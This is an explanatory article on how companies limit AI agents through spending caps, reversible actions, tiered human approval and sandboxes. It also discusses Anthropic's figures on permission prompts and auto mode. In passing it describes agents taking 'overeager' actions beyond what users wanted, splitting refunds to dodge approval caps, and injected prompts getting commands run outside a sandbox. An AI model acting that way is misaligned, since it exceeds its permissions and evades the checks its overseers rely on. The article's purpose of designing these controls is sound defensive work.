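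EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has asked for comments on its own draft framework for agents. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single protocol to win, because that probably won't happen.

A company that wants to limit its purchasing agents may find a product before it finds a standard. Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, lets a business give each agent credentials, define permitted purchases and set spending limits that apply at the point of payment. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a completed pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within such limits. The article gives no figures on refused payments, so it shows that permitted purchases work but not how well the system blocks others.

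### Making actions reversible

A company can also reduce harm by making an action easy to undo:

| Action | Reversible version | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data | Hide it at once and erase it after a delay | Nobody notices before the delay ends |
| Send an email | Save a draft, or hold the message for ten minutes | The person who reads the draft misses the error |
| Change records | Try the change on a copy, then on a few records, and keep the old values | Other systems act on the wrong values first |
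| Release software | Give it to 1% of users and keep the old version ready | The new version changes data in a way the old one cannot read |
| Pay suppliers | Collect payments in a queue and send them once a day | Nobody checks the queue |

The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake. Railway's 48 hours would be plenty for a deletion that stops customers from collecting their cars. But if an agent deletes an archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday, before staff return. A week or a month would be safer for data that people rarely use, and the extra storage is usually cheap.

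The agent must not be able to shorten the delay, empty the trash or delete the backups. Backups should therefore be in a separate account whose credentials no agent can access. The company should also practise restoring them, to find out whether they are complete before it needs them.

Some products let users prevent an agent from deleting files. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can open a folder in a mode that permits reading and writing but not deletion. An agent that can write to a file may still be able to replace its contents with something useless, so the company also needs to keep older versions.

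Staged changes are also easier to review than the commands that would make them. If an agent proposes to update prices, for example, software can show each product's old and new price and flag any change of more than 20%.

A company cannot take back a disclosed customer list or an email that a customer has already read, and a payment may be hard to recover. It therefore has to prevent such actions, cap them or have a person approve them first.

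### Approval above the cap

Approval works best for actions that exceed a cap. The support agent can issue refunds of up to $50 each by itself, to a total of $1,000 a day, and a person decides on anything beyond either limit. Without the daily limit, an agent could avoid approval by splitting a $2,000 refund into 40 refunds of $50. The company also needs a cap on the total refunded for each order to catch smaller splits, such as a $400 refund paid as eight refunds of $50.

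Hartman's draft sorts requests for credentials into three tiers:

| Tier | Requests | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, authorised in advance and normal for this agent | Automatic, in less than 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | Moderate-risk or unusual | A person answers a notification, and the broker refuses the request if nobody answers within five minutes |
| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves while the agent waits, and proves their identity with a method such as a security key |

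Codes sent by text message are not acceptable in the third tier. The broker sends each request to someone who understands it, such as the finance team for a billing request. The draft also suggests passing unanswered requests to a manager or backup, so a company has to decide how many people to try before the broker refuses the request. The draft's basic version has only automatic approval, and the next level adds both human tiers.

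A serious limitation of these approvals is that they cover credentials rather than the actions taken with them. In the draft's example, an agent asks for 60 seconds of access to post in a company's engineering channel on Slack. The request includes the channel and a short reason but not the message, so approving it lets the agent post anything there for a minute. For a payment, the approval should cover the exact amount and recipient, and become invalid if either changes.

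Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the approver the action and its details, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The approver should be able to allow the action once, edit it, narrow it or refuse it. A prompt that says only "Allow this action?" leaves out facts that would make a person suspicious. For a refund, these might be that the agent wants to pay $180 to a card the customer has never used, and that the card number came from the text of an email.

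The approval must also come through a channel the agent does not control. Under the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues, a click in the agent's own interface does not count as authorization, so the authorization server has to confirm the approval, for example through a phone app. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing standard for such requests, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, does not fit well when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task, and that more design work may be needed.

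An approval system also gives attackers a target. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can let a command run outside. In Cowork's first version, no component could grant an exception, so an attacker could not obtain one by persuasion.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic published three figures in May 2026 that often come up in arguments about approvals. They measure different things:

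| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | Share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approved | How many of the approved actions were harmful |
| 84% | Fall in the number of prompts after Anthropic added a sandbox | Whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully |
| 83% | Share of "overeager" actions that an automatic check stopped before they ran | How many harmless actions it also stopped |

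Claude Code originally asked for permission to write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic found that, within weeks, users paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. The 93% figure is consistent with this finding but does not prove it.

The sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project's folder, and blocks the network by default. A user who would have had 1,000 approval prompts now gets about 160. If users still refused 7% of them, they would refuse 11 instead of 70. Blocking the network may have made the other 59 refusals unnecessary. But the agent can now overwrite the project's files without asking, so the user needs a copy of them elsewhere.

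The automatic check, called auto mode, replaces some human decisions with a model's. It stops 83% of overeager actions, which are those that go beyond what the user wanted, so 17 of every 100 still run. That may be better than a tired user would do, but Anthropic gives no comparable rate for people. This failure rate is too high for the check to be the only protection against unwanted permanent deletions.

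Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and interrupt the agent more often while it works. They watch for trouble instead of judging every step. This approach suits a developer who is following the work and can undo a bad edit, but it would not stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

### Fewer approvals or more

The argument for requiring fewer approvals is that reviewers can give each one more attention. A person who spends 30 seconds on each of 200 refunds a day needs 100 minutes and probably gives the 150th little thought. If routine refunds within the caps go through automatically and only five unusual ones need approval, the same person can spend five minutes on each, including looking up the order, and finish in 25 minutes.

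Approvals also depend on expertise, since asking people to approve a command they cannot understand mainly makes them responsible for it. A developer may be able to judge a command that finds and deletes temporary files, but Anthropic does not expect an office worker to, so Cowork relies on fixed boundaries instead.

The argument for more approvals is that rules and filters catch only what somebody anticipated. A person may notice that a supplier's new bank account looks odd even if the payment is within every cap. Users who approve 93% of prompts still refuse the other 7%, and some of those refusals presumably prevent harm. Surapani and colleagues would require a person's approval for every external message, payment, deletion, permission change and software release.

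That list is too broad for an agent whose job is to send messages or issue refunds, because a person would have to approve nearly everything it did. AP2's open mandates are a better model for such work, since the user approves a set of limits once and the agent acts within them. The list makes more sense for an agent that rarely takes these actions, such as a research assistant, for which a payment would be unusual.

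The EU AI Act, which some people cite to argue for more approvals, is a better argument for a reliable stop button. The Act requires that people can oversee and interrupt high-risk AI systems. Surapani and colleagues think a consent screen at the start does not meet this requirement, but a company can let a person stop an agent at any time without having them approve each step.

On balance, fewer approvals are better if enforced limits replace them. A company could cut approval prompts by 84% either by running the agent in a sandbox or by approving 84% of requests automatically, but only the sandbox limits what the agent can do. The remaining approvals should cover actions that are hard to reverse, exceed a cap or involve a new recipient.

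The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic's figures come from coding, and none measures whether people catch more harmful actions when they see fewer prompts. Surapani and colleagues call the right number of prompts an unresolved research question. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work in NIST's cybersecurity division, warned at the Authenticate 2026 conference that policies for agents must avoid "consent exhaustion".

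A company can collect better evidence by testing its own approvers. Hartman suggests limiting how many requests each agent can make, forcing a pause after a run of approvals, and occasionally presenting a harmless request as suspicious to check whether the approver is paying attention. Planting fake refunds with a wrong amount or an unfamiliar card would test more directly whether approvers catch errors, provided the refund tool never pays out the fake refunds. If approvers miss four out of ten of these, sending them more requests will probably make the problem worse, and the company should lower the cap or add a delay.
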